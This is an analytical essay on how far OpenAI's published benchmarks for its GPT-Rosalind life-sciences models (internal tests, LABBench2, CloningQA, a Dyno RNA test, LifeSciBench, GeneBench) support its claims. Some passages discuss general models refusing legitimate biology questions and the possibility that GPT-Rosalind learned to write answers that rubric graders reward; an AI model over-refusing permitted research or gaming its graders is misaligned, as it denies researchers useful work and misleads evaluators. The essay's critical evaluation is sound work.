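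The strongest argument against private tests is that outsiders can't find their mistakes. Phylo found wrong reference answers in BixBench because it could read the questions, and Shao and colleagues later revised about a third of them. OpenAI's internal tests may be better, but if they contained just as many errors, nobody outside the company would know.

The developer also decides which results to publish. If it has tests in ten categories and its new model wins five, it can publish only those five. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this in April, and it did report its mixed result on LABBench2. But LABBench2 is public, so readers could have noticed missing tasks, while they can't know how many internal categories there were.

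A developer could keep most of the benefits of secrecy and still allow some checking by publishing a few sample questions from each category, or by letting an independent group run the full test and report the scores. In June, Jiao told Buntz that OpenAI would put portions of three newer tests, LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench, on independent leaderboards that all leading AI companies could use, but she made no such promise about the April tests.

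### What five wins out of five can establish

GPT-Rosalind's wins in all five categories are harder to attribute to luck than its narrow lead on BixBench. If it and GPT-5.4 were equally good and the categories were independent, GPT-Rosalind would win all five about 3% of the time. Its wins over GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 add little evidence, because GPT-5.4 was the newest of the three and presumably the hardest to beat.

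This calculation depends on two assumptions that outsiders can't check. The first is that the five results are independent. If the categories share questions, or if one grader favors GPT-Rosalind's style of answer, a single advantage could decide all five. The second is that OpenAI showed every category it tested. If it had tested ten, GPT-Rosalind would win at least five about 62% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

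GPT-Rosalind is probably better than its predecessors at this kind of work, since OpenAI trained it for that purpose. The result is more useful as a sign that the training helped than as a measure of how much it helped.

Even a real improvement might not come from a better understanding of biology. General models refuse some biology questions for safety reasons, and a grader would normally count a refusal as a wrong answer. If two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, but one refuses ten questions, including seven it could have answered, that model scores 63% and the other scores 70%. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June), unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If it did the same with the April model, part of the gain could come from fewer refusals. That part would still benefit approved researchers, but it would not reflect "deeper understanding".

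GPT-Rosalind's lead in every category doesn't show how it compares with models from other companies, which OpenAI left out of these tests. It also doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind performs well in absolute terms, since a model that improved from 10% to 15% in every category would lead in all of them too. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the model does not replace expert judgment or real-world validation.

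OpenAI's later results don't show whether the April gains were large or whether later models kept them, because OpenAI has changed its tests. Its product page, *Rosalind*, lists four newer benchmarks and none of the April categories. It also uses a different measure, "performance per token", where a token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. A model can improve by 25% on this measure by getting the same score with 20% fewer tokens (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

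## LABBench2 and the RNA test with Dyno Therapeutics

LABBench2's questions are public, so outsiders can check more about it than about OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind (April) beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the benchmark's 11 tasks and improved most on CloningQA.

Laurent (2026) announced the *LABBench2* benchmark on 5 February for Edison Scientific, the company that later made BixBench3. It succeeds LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. Most of its 1,912 questions require open answers, and many require the model to find the right document first. In the accompanying paper, *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) found that models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench.

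The questions belong to 11 families, which are presumably OpenAI's 11 "tasks". The last column shows each family's best score in August 2026, from the leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* page.

| Family | What the model has to do | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a research paper and answer a question from its full text | 168 | 85.1% |
| PatentQA | Find a patent and answer a question from it | 121 | 90.9% |
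| TrialQA | Find a clinical trial and answer a question about it | 120 | 93.3% |
| SourceQuality | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 150 | 90.0% |
| SuppQA2 | Find an answer in a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |
| FigQA2 | Find a paper and interpret one of its figures | 101 | 42.6% |
| TableQA2 | Find a paper and interpret one of its tables | 100 | 70.0% |
| DbQA2 | Look up a fact in a specialized biological database | 86 | 45.3% |
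| ProtocolQA2 | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 125 | 61.6% |
| SeqQA2 | Analyze biological sequences or design short pieces of DNA | 400 | 44.2% |
| CloningQA | Design a complete DNA-cloning experiment | 14 | 35.7% |

FigQA2 and TableQA2 each have two easier versions as well, one that gives the model the paper and one that gives it just the image. With the image, the best scores rise to 66.3% for figures and 95.0% for tables. The best models can therefore read almost any table they are given, but they often fail to find the table themselves.

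GPT-5.2 led the overall ranking, averaging 60.9% with tools and high reasoning effort and 34.5% without tools. Neither GPT-Rosalind nor GPT-5.4 appears in that ranking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model page from August 2026, lists much higher scores of 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, though different settings may account for part of the increase.

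LABBench2 scores seem easier to reproduce than BixBench scores. In June 2026, testers reran GPT-5.2 on six of the families with settings close to the originals. All their results on Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page were within 4 points of the paper's. OpenAI's and Phylo's BixBench scores for GPT-5.2 were 31 points apart. Laurent and colleagues published their test software, which probably made the rerun much easier.

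### Six wins out of eleven

Suppose GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.4 were equally good, and chance alone decided which won each of the eleven families, with no ties. GPT-Rosalind would then win at least six families 50% of the time, at least seven 27% of the time, at least eight 11% of the time and at least nine 3% of the time.

So the count alone is no evidence that GPT-Rosalind was better overall. GPT-Rosalind would have needed about nine wins for the count to be as convincing as its five wins out of five on the internal tests.

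OpenAI did not say whether GPT-Rosalind lost all five of the other families or tied some of them. Ties could make its result look slightly better. With six wins, three losses and two ties, the chance of winning at least six of the nine decided families would be 25%.

The size of each gain would be more informative, but OpenAI's launch text has no scores for any family. Here are two invented sets of results that both fit "6 out of 11":

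| | Six families | Five families | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, small losses | +10 points each | −1 point each | +5 points |
| Small gains, large losses | +1 point each | −10 points each | −4 points |

OpenAI also did not name the families GPT-Rosalind won, apart from CloningQA. Seven of the eleven mainly test finding and reading documents, and training in chemistry or genomics may not make a general model much better at that. The other four, DbQA2, ProtocolQA2, SeqQA2 and CloningQA, are closer to what OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind for. The announcement doesn't show whether the model won all four of these and only two of the other seven, which would be a respectable result for a specialized model.

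Some families also leave little room for improvement. The best score on TrialQA is already 93.3%, so a perfect model would answer only eight more of the 120 questions correctly.

### Designing a cloning experiment

Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into another piece that a cell will copy. The second piece is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. Biologists use cloning to make many copies of a gene or to get bacteria to produce a protein.

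Suppose a laboratory wants bacteria to glow green. It has to insert a jellyfish gene for a fluorescent protein into a plasmid. The traditional method has four steps:

1. Choose two restriction enzymes, which are proteins that cut DNA at a particular short sequence. EcoRI, for example, cuts at GAATTC and BamHI at GGATCC. Both must cut the plasmid once, where the gene should go, and neither may cut the gene.
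2. Design two primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch to copy. Part of each primer has to match the gene, and the rest adds a cutting site for one of the enzymes.
3. Copy the gene with PCR, a reaction that multiplies the DNA between two primers. Then cut the copies and the plasmid with the enzymes, so that their ends fit together.
4. Join the ends with ligase, an enzyme that seals the gene into the ring.

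Using two different enzymes gives the gene two different ends, so it can only go in the right way around.

The plan fails if the gene contains GAATTC, because EcoRI would then cut the gene in two. A given six-letter sequence appears about once every 4,096 letters (4⁶) in random DNA. The sequences in CloningQA are often 3,000 letters or longer, and a random 3,000-letter sequence has about a 50% chance of containing the site. A model that picks a popular enzyme without searching the sequence will therefore often get the design wrong.

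Long sequences are also hard for models to copy accurately. A model that wrote each letter correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce 3,000 letters without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), while a short program would copy them perfectly. This is probably why Laurent and colleagues found that access to tools raised scores substantially and made the models much more alike.

CloningQA requires a complete design, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step of the protocol. It covers traditional cloning, Gibson assembly and Golden Gate cloning. Gibson assembly joins pieces of DNA that have overlapping ends. Golden Gate cloning uses enzymes that cut beside their recognition site, which allows several pieces to be joined in a chosen order.

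The model writes its design in a simple fixed notation that a program can read. The program checks the individual parts and then simulates the whole experiment. For the glowing bacteria, it could simulate copying the gene with the proposed primers, cutting the gene and the plasmid, and joining the pieces, then check that the result is the intended ring.

Any design that works in the simulation can pass, even if the question's author would have done it differently. A design that passes can still fail in the lab, for example because a reaction gives too little DNA or the bacteria don't take up the plasmid.

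### The CloningQA gain rests on 14 questions

The test has only 14 questions, so each is worth about 7 percentage points. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.286 for GPT-5.2, or 4 correct answers, with a standard error of 0.125. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 53%.

OpenAI called the CloningQA improvement the "most notable" but did not give its size. Even if GPT-Rosalind solved every problem that GPT-5.4 solved, it would need six more correct answers, a gain of 43 points, to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A gain of 21 points would look impressive in a chart but would represent only three more correct answers.

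The order of models on the leaderboard can change easily. In June 2026, Edison Scientific listed Gemini 3 Pro as the CloningQA leader at 0.429, or 6 of 14. By August the leader was Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.357, or 5 of 14. Both versions of the page list five models and 32 runs, so new results probably did not cause the change. The August page labels its scores as means, which suggests that Edison Scientific had switched from showing the best run to averaging the runs.

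#### Three ways to deliver the DNA

Testers can paste the DNA sequences into the prompt, supply them as files, or make the model look them up. Running all three versions would produce up to 42 answers, each worth 2.4 points, but it would not triple the evidence, because a model that doesn't understand Golden Gate cloning will probably fail the same problem in every version.

For a model that scores 0.286, the standard error would fall from 0.12 to 0.07 if results on the three versions were unrelated, and would stay at 0.12 if they always agreed.

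The versions also differ in difficulty. Laurent and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had tools, they did better with files than with pasted sequences, probably because the sequences are long. All the models did very badly when they had to look the sequences up. OpenAI did not say which version it used, so its CloningQA result would be hard to compare with the leaderboard even if it had published the score.

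#### Refusals

In the June rerun, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the 14 cloning questions, or five or six, for biosecurity reasons. It answered four of the remaining eight or nine correctly. If it had done equally well on the questions it refused, its score would have risen from 29% to between 44% and 50%.

GPT-Rosalind could therefore have gained two or three correct answers here by refusing less often, even if it was no better at cloning. This assumes that GPT-5.4 refused about as often as GPT-5.2, but OpenAI did not report whether it did. A count of refusals for each model would show how much of the improvement was new ability. Fewer refusals may also have helped GPT-Rosalind on the internal tests.

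### Predicting and designing RNA

Dyno Therapeutics seems not to have published its own account of the RNA test OpenAI ran with it, but OpenAI's competitor Anthropic describes what appears to be the same test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention 57 human results, unpublished RNA sequences and two tasks, prediction and design.

In Anthropic's version, the participant starts with a small set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but does not learn what the experiment measured. The participant must predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences with the highest possible numbers.

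RNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. The chain can fold back on itself, with G pairing with C and A with U, and its shape often affects what it does. Here is a much simplified, invented set of measurements:

| Sequence | First and last letters pair? | Second and seventh letters pair? | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAAAAGC | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| GCUUUUGC | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| GCAAAACC | Yes | No | 4 |
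| ACAAAAGC | No | Yes | 4 |
| ACAAAACC | No | No | 1 |

The better prediction for the value of CGAAAACG is 8, because its first letter pairs with its last and its second with its seventh. A participant who only compared letters would get this wrong, because the sequence is most similar letter by letter to the two that end in CC, whose values are 4 and 1.

For the design task, the participant might add another pair and propose GGCAAAAGCC. This sequence will beat everything in the table if more pairs always help, but it could do worse if the molecule also needs unpaired ends, so a good designer has to extrapolate from the data cautiously.

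#### How Dyno scores the answers

Anthropic says the prediction score is the Spearman correlation, which measures whether the predictions put the sequences in the right order. With n sequences and no ties, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the correct order of four sequences is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model swaps the last two. Two ranks are off by one, so the score is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A model that gets the order exactly right scores 1, even if all its predicted values are ten times too high.

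A model can score well overall by separating bad sequences from average ones, even if it cannot tell the best ones apart, and the best ones matter most to a drug designer. In June 2026 Anthropic also began to report the correlation for the top 5% of sequences, because this measure separated recent models more clearly.

The design score is the value of the best sequence a participant proposes. Dyno scores designs automatically, so it presumably calculates their values instead of making and measuring each RNA. If so, a high score would not guarantee that the RNA works in a cell.

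#### Unpublished sequences

The sequences and aims of this test aren't public, so a model can't have learned the answers from the internet. Its score has to come from analyzing the data it receives, though the model can use general knowledge about RNA, as the human participants could.

Dyno also graded Anthropic's submissions itself, so Anthropic did not need to see the answers. OpenAI did not describe who graded its submissions.

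#### The 57 people

According to Anthropic, the 57 participants came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, starting in 2018. Anthropic calls them "candidates", so Dyno probably used the test in hiring. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The comparison is therefore with skilled people who had limited time, some of whom may have had only the software available in 2018.

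GPT-Rosalind's best prediction ranked above the 95th percentile of these scores, so at most two of the 57 people did better. Its best design ranked around the 84th percentile, so about nine people did better. Percentiles are imprecise with so few people. The same design could easily have ranked at the 79th or 89th percentile against another 57 equally skilled experts.

### The best of ten attempts

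Both rankings are for the best of ten submissions by GPT-Rosalind, and ten tries are a large advantage. To see how large, suppose that somebody draws ten scores at random from the experts' own results. Write each score's percentile as a number between 0 and 1. The probability that one draw is at or below x is x, so the probability that all ten are is x¹⁰. The average percentile of the best draw is then:

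∫₀¹ (1 − x¹⁰) dx = 1 − 1/11 = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The best of ten random expert scores would on average be at the 91st percentile, and would be above the 95th about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). GPT-Rosalind's prediction result is therefore better than the average best of ten, but not unusually so.

The design result is below that average. The best of ten random expert scores would be at or below the 84th percentile only about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). Taken literally, this suggests GPT-Rosalind's typical design was somewhat worse than a typical expert's.

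That reading is probably too harsh, because ten attempts by the same model are likely to be similar. If the model uses the same method every time, the tenth attempt adds little to the first. The table shows the results to expect if the ten attempts are equivalent to fewer than ten independent draws from the experts' scores.

| Independent draws | Average percentile of the best | Chance of beating the 95th percentile | Chance of being at or below the 84th |
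|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 5% | 84% |
| 2 | 67th | 10% | 71% |
| 5 | 83rd | 23% | 42% |
| 10 | 91st | 40% | 17% |

The average with five draws is almost exactly GPT-Rosalind's design result. A prediction score above the 95th percentile would be good evidence that the model was better than most experts if it came from a single draw.

Anthropic's results also suggest that strong models do better than randomly chosen experts. Anthropic ran each model eight times, and every run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at least matched the human median on both tasks. If each run were only as good as a randomly chosen expert, the chance of all eight reaching the median on a given task would be 1 in 256. GPT-Rosalind came out at about the same time, and its typical attempt was probably above the median too, at least for prediction.

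#### What "best" might mean

OpenAI did not explain how it chose the best submission. If Dyno graded all ten and OpenAI reported the highest score, the choice depended on answers that a customer would not have. If the model picked its own best prediction by testing it on part of the training data, a customer could do the same.

Choosing afterward is more realistic for design, because laboratories often make several candidates and keep the one that works best. But in Anthropic's version, a single submission can already contain several designs, and only the best one counts. If OpenAI used the same rule, its result is the best design from ten batches, and the customer might have to make and test every design to find it.

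Whether the model saw its earlier scores also matters. In a separate experiment reported in June, Anthropic gave models much more time and eight earlier reports with their scores. Its strongest models improved on every measure except the prediction score for all sequences. Anthropic warned against comparing those results with the human results because the people had no earlier attempts to learn from. If GPT-Rosalind's ten submissions built on one another, the same warning applies to OpenAI's percentiles.

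The 57 expert scores in the comparison appear to come from 57 people, so each person probably has one score. Neither company states whether a person could submit more than once.

#### Comparing GPT-Rosalind with Claude

Anthropic reports the average of its eight runs instead of the best. On average, Claude Mythos Preview beat the 75th percentile on both tasks and the 90th on prediction, but it did not beat the top human on either. An average above the 90th percentile on prediction could easily be a better result than GPT-Rosalind's, even though it looks lower.

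The two measures can give very different results for the same model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a later Claude model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had an average prediction score above the 90th percentile, and that one of its eight runs beat every human participant. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic could have reported only that run and said that the model outperformed all 57 experts.

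## The tests OpenAI documented from June 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June, it replaced the five April categories with four named tests. It has published much more about these tests than it did about the categories, including papers on two of them. In its system card, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.5, the general model it started from, so the difference in scores is a fairly direct measure of what the extra life sciences training added.

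| Test | Subject | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Drug chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 points |
| GeneBench | Long analyses in genetics | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 points |
| LabWorkBench | Laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 points |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks of many kinds | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 points |

If the runs were independent, leads of these sizes would need about 350 questions on LabWorkBench, 900 on LifeSciBench, 2,700 on MedChemBench and 9,200 on GeneBench to reach two standard errors. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, so its lead is slightly under two standard errors. GeneBench had 103 problems in April, so its lead amounts to about one problem. OpenAI has not published the size of the other two tests. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the number of questions needed, but probably not enough to make the GeneBench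 lead convincing.

### Drug chemistry and laboratory protocols

MedChemBench is based on the work of medicinal chemists, who try to turn a molecule with some useful effect into a drug. OpenAI says its tasks include reading chemical structures from images, predicting how potent or toxic a molecule is, planning how to make it, and balancing several properties at once. For example, a good chemist might well choose a compound that lasts for hours in the body over one that is four times as potent but that the liver destroys within minutes. Both models failed nearly three quarters of the benchmark's questions.

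LabWorkBench tests models on how a change to a protocol affects the result. Yunyun Wang of OpenAI told Buntz that it draws on changes scientists have made to their protocols. For example, a biologist copying DNA might raise the temperature at which the primers attach. This reduces unwanted copies, but if the temperature is too high, the primers don't attach at all.

OpenAI has not published the answer format of LabWorkBench, so it is unclear how far 63.2% is above guessing.

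Joy Jiao has described GPT-5.5 as grading answers with experts' rubrics. This is true of LifeSciBench and probably of these two tests, but OpenAI grades GeneBench with a script.

### GeneBench

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 103 problems that each require a chain of decisions. A typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice leads to a different answer. The agent gets data files and a short description of the quantity to estimate, but no advice about the method.

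One problem is about genes that affect LDL cholesterol, the kind linked to heart disease. Researchers invited 520 people to a study, and the agent must find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest effect on their untreated cholesterol. It can't simply compare the laboratory results, for three reasons:

- **Treatment.** Some people take statins, which lower cholesterol. The agent has to estimate their untreated levels, using 100 people for whom the files also contain an untreated measurement.
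- **Attendance.** People with high cholesterol were more likely to come to the laboratory. The agent has to give extra weight to the kinds of people who mostly stayed away.
- **Faulty variants.** The measurements of two variants are unreliable, and the agent has to remove both.

The correct answer is variant 42, an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy, and an average untreated level of 123.09 mg/dL among everyone invited. The script accepts an answer only if all three numbers are right, within a small tolerance. GPT-5.5 solved this problem in 42.4% of its runs.

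Li and Ho found that models usually detect the clues but often fail to act on them. In another problem, GPT-5.4 identified that the effect of one variant had the wrong sign. It corrected the sign in its calculation, then reported the uncorrected direction as its answer. GPT-5.5 kept the correction in its answer.

Because the data are simulated, the reference answer doesn't depend on one analyst's habits, as it often does in BixBench. Li and Ho also ran plausible but wrong analyses to check that their results clearly differed from the reference answer. However, simulated data lack some of the irregularities of real studies.

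#### GPT-5.5's lower score in June

GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% on GeneBench in April but only 20.4% in the June system card. Lower reasoning effort is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model used about 24,800 tokens per problem in April and about 24,300 in June. Random variation between runs can't have moved the April score much either, since Li and Ho averaged about 54 runs per problem.

OpenAI had probably changed the problems. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) presented a harder successor on 30 June, with 54 of the original problems substantially redesigned. OpenAI may have used a partly revised set for the system card four weeks earlier, but it has not explained the difference.

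The only fair baseline for the June model's 21.6% is therefore the 20.4% from the same system card.

### LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench covers a much wider range of work, from interpreting data and designing experiments to judging whether a treatment is ready for human trials. According to Liu and colleagues, 173 scientists wrote its 750 tasks. All had a PhD in a relevant field and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. More than half of the tasks come with files, such as images, tables or DNA sequences. The model may search the web but must answer in one reply, so it can't ask what the user meant.

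Each task has its own rubric, with about 25 criteria per task and 19,020 in total. An answer's score is the share of points it earns, and it passes if it earns at least 70%.

One sample task involves an antibody that might treat Alzheimer's disease by acting on microglia, the brain's immune cells. Researchers tested the antibody in mice that had human microglia but no normal immune system, and the results were promising. The model must judge whether these results are enough evidence to support the antibody as a treatment.

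Of the rubric's 72 points, 5 are for the correct verdict, that the evidence is not enough, and 67 are for specific reasons, such as 9 points for explaining that the experiment can't show whether any dose is both safe and effective. An answer with the right verdict and only three of the 9-point reasons would fail with 32 points, or 44%, while one that gave every reason but reached the wrong verdict would pass with 93%.

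That rubric rewards thoroughness, which researchers often want in a review of the evidence. Like any such checklist, it also favors long answers.

Before release, 453 other experts rated the tasks, and more than 96% of the ratings were favorable on each of four questions, including whether the task was realistic. OpenAI's description of LifeSciBench as "externally expert-judged" refers to these ratings of the tasks, since GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

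#### Results for five models

| Model | Tasks passed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 36.1% | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.7% | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 0.479 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0% | 0.399 |

Liu and colleagues do not specify the version of GPT-Rosalind. It was almost certainly the June model, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier.

The lead of 10.4 points over GPT-5.5 on 750 tasks is more than four standard errors, even if the runs are independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain it, though chance could plausibly explain the leads on BixBench and GeneBench.

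GPT-Rosalind had the highest score on 386 of the 750 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole leader on 214. That leaves at most 150 for the other three models combined, so a laboratory with access to both GPT-Rosalind and Gemini might benefit from trying both on its own work.

#### Two sets of scores

The pass rates in the paper are much lower than the scores in the system card, which OpenAI published two weeks earlier.

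| Source | Measure | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, 3 June | "pass@1" | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 points |
| Paper, 17 June | Tasks passed | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points |
| Paper, 17 June | Mean score, as a percentage | 57.6% | 51.9% | 5.7 points |

OpenAI has not explained the difference. A different version of GPT-Rosalind can't account for all of it, because GPT-5.5's score differs too.

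The system card's figures look more like the paper's mean scores than its pass rates, in both level and size of the lead. OpenAI may have reported mean scores from an earlier set of tasks and labeled them "pass@1". The tasks or their categories were probably still changing, since OpenAI described six areas of work on 3 June and the paper has seven. A lower pass mark could also have produced the higher figures.

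The 36.1% figure is better to quote than 63.4%, because Liu and colleagues explain how they calculated it. The choice matters because it may determine whether readers think the model succeeds or fails at most research tasks.

### Better judgment, but not better sequences

GPT-Rosalind's advantage depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives these pass rates:

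| Kind of task | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking laboratory results to treatments for patients | 57.7% | 36.8% | 20.9 points |
| Text only | 45.1% | 29.9% | 15.2 points |
| With files or web links | 28.1% | 21.9% | 6.2 points |

Both models score lower on tasks that include files or links, though part of the drop may be because those tasks are harder in other ways. GPT-Rosalind's lead also shrinks on these tasks, from 15.2 points to 6.2, so its extra training seems to have helped less with reading data than with reasoning about a written problem.

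GPT-Rosalind did even worse on tasks that needed an exact answer, passing 14.8% of those that required a number and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or a chemical structure. Its average score was 0.086 higher than GPT-5.5's on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 0.079 higher on criteria about designing experiments, but only 0.001 higher on criteria about constructing something, such as a piece of DNA.

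OpenAI points out that exact answers leave less room for partial credit, which lowers pass rates. This can't explain why GPT-Rosalind didn't improve on GPT-5.5, because both models faced the same criteria.

BixBench consists mostly of work with files and exact answers. If OpenAI trained the April model in a similar way, this could help explain why it gained so little on BixBench.

Even on tasks that require exact work, the rubrics can pass an answer that would not work. In a sample task from the paper, the model designs six primers for joining three pieces of DNA. The rubric has 100 points and deducts 6 for an error in the part of a primer that makes one piece fit the next. A design with one such error could score 94% and pass, although the pieces would not join. CloningQA avoids this problem by simulating the whole experiment.

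### GPT-5.5 as the grader

GPT-5.5 graded its own answers and those of GPT-Rosalind, which was trained from it. Language models often give higher scores to text that resembles their own, which could have helped both OpenAI models against Gemini and Grok. This bias is a less obvious explanation for GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5, because it should raise GPT-5.5's own scores at least as much.

A bigger concern is that GPT-Rosalind improved most where the grader had to interpret prose and hardly at all where the grader could check a sequence letter by letter. The model may have become better at scientific judgment, which is what OpenAI trained it for. It may also have learned to write answers that rubrics reward, with more caveats and more explicit reasons. OpenAI uses LifeSciBench to guide development, so it would not be surprising if the model had learned some of this.

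RAND warns that grading by language models is biased and can disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields. The best safeguard is to have experts grade some of the same answers. Liu and colleagues did this for a sample and compared the experts' scores with the automatic ones, but they give no figures for how often the two agreed. They also don't name the automatic grader, which is known only from Jiao's interview.

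Publishing the agreement rate would help a great deal, especially with separate figures for each model. A grader that scores only GPT-Rosalind 5 points too high could create half of its lead, while the same error applied to every model would leave the ranking unchanged.

#### No Anthropic models

LifeSciBench has no scores for Anthropic's models. Liu and colleagues don't give a reason, but Li and Ho had left those models out of the April GeneBench paper because of restrictions in Anthropic's terms of service. By the end of June, Li and Ho had tested Claude Opus 4.8 on GeneBench-Pro, where it scored 16.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 12.0%. A Claude model might therefore have come second on LifeSciBench, or even first.

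### Performance per token

On its product page, OpenAI advertises the four tests by "increase in performance per token" instead of by score. It doesn't define the measure or name the models, but the system card's figures reproduce all four percentages with this formula:

increase = (new score / old score) / (new tokens / old tokens) − 1

On GeneBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) scored 21.6% with an average of 16,721 output tokens, and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% with 24,270. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore scored 1.059 times as high with 0.689 times as many tokens, so its score per output token was 53.7% higher (1.059 / 0.689 = 1.537).

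| Test | Score ratio | Token ratio | Advertised increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | 1.059 | 0.689 | 53.7% |
| LabWorkBench | 1.133 | 0.947 | 19.6% |
| MedChemBench | 1.096 | 0.928 | 18.0% |
| LifeSciBench | 1.078 | 1.033 | 4.42% |

The largest advertised percentage is therefore for the test with the smallest gain in score. If GPT-Rosalind had only matched GPT-5.5's score on GeneBench, OpenAI could still have advertised an increase of 45%. Its score could have fallen to 14.1% before the measure showed no improvement. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind used slightly more tokens than GPT-5.5, which reduces the advertised figure.

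Using fewer tokens makes answers cheaper and usually faster, but a model can also do well on this measure by giving up early. In the April GeneBench paper, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off scored only 1.9%, using about 600 tokens per problem. By this measure, it still performed about three times as well as GPT-5.5 at extra high effort.

A fairer comparison would give a general model the same number of tokens. In April, lowering GPT-5.5's effort setting from extra high to high cut its token use by 29% and its GeneBench score from 25.0% to 22.2%. GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens than the full-effort baseline and scored slightly higher. With equal token use, its advantage may be 3 or 4 points, which is larger than its raw lead of 1.2 points but much less striking than the 53.7% figure.

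### Could fewer refusals explain the lead?

OpenAI trained the June model, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious ones. Fewer refusals could therefore explain part of the June model's lead, as they could on the April tests.

If the two models were equally able and only GPT-5.5 refused questions, a refusal rate of about 12% would explain GPT-Rosalind's whole lead on LabWorkBench, where it scored 63.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8. The rate is the lead divided by GPT-Rosalind's score, assuming the refused questions are as hard as the rest. It would be 9% on MedChemBench and 6% on GeneBench. On LifeSciBench, it would be 7% by the system card's scores and 29% by the paper's pass rates.

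Neither model's refusal rate on these tests seems to have been published. Rates of 6% to 12% are plausible, given that GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the cloning questions in LABBench2. They are less plausible for GeneBench, where most problems are statistical analyses of simulated data.

The results on exact outputs are evidence that refusing less did not raise GPT-Rosalind's scores much. Requests to design DNA are among the more likely to be refused, so a model that refused less should have gained a lot on these tasks, but GPT-Rosalind gained almost nothing. OpenAI may have removed the riskiest tasks from LifeSciBench beforehand, in which case GPT-5.5 would probably have refused few of the rest.

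#### OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities

The system card also has scores on six tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. GPT-5.5 Pro is a version of GPT-5.5 that uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
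| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological risks | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that certain proteins bind to | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

OpenAI writes that the June model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. In OpenAI's figures, the model scored lower than GPT-5.5 on three tests, although two of these gaps are under a point and could easily be due to chance.

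Refusals also seem likely on virology questions, so GPT-Rosalind's lower score on them is more evidence against the refusal explanation. It isn't conclusive, because developers sometimes run such tests on special versions of a model that don't refuse, and OpenAI doesn't say which versions it used.

GPT-Rosalind's 9.2-point lead on TroubleshootingBench is consistent with its lead on LabWorkBench. Both tests are about protocols that OpenAI describes as unavailable online, so the model may have improved at practical laboratory reasoning. But the TroubleshootingBench lead is only about 1.6 standard errors on 156 questions, and the model did no better than GPT-5.5 on published protocols.

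Comparing the models only on questions that both answered would settle the matter.

### GeneBench-Pro and newer models

GeneBench-Pro has 129 problems. To build it, Li and Ho withdrew three of the original 103 because of fatal flaws, redesigned 54 and added 29. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the final problems. One reviewer found that a reference solution implemented the intended statistical method incorrectly, so the grader could have rejected a correct analysis. Simulated data therefore don't guarantee correct reference answers, and the earlier GeneBench scores are probably based in part on faulty problems.

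The problems are also very long. Reviewers estimated that a typical one would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI.

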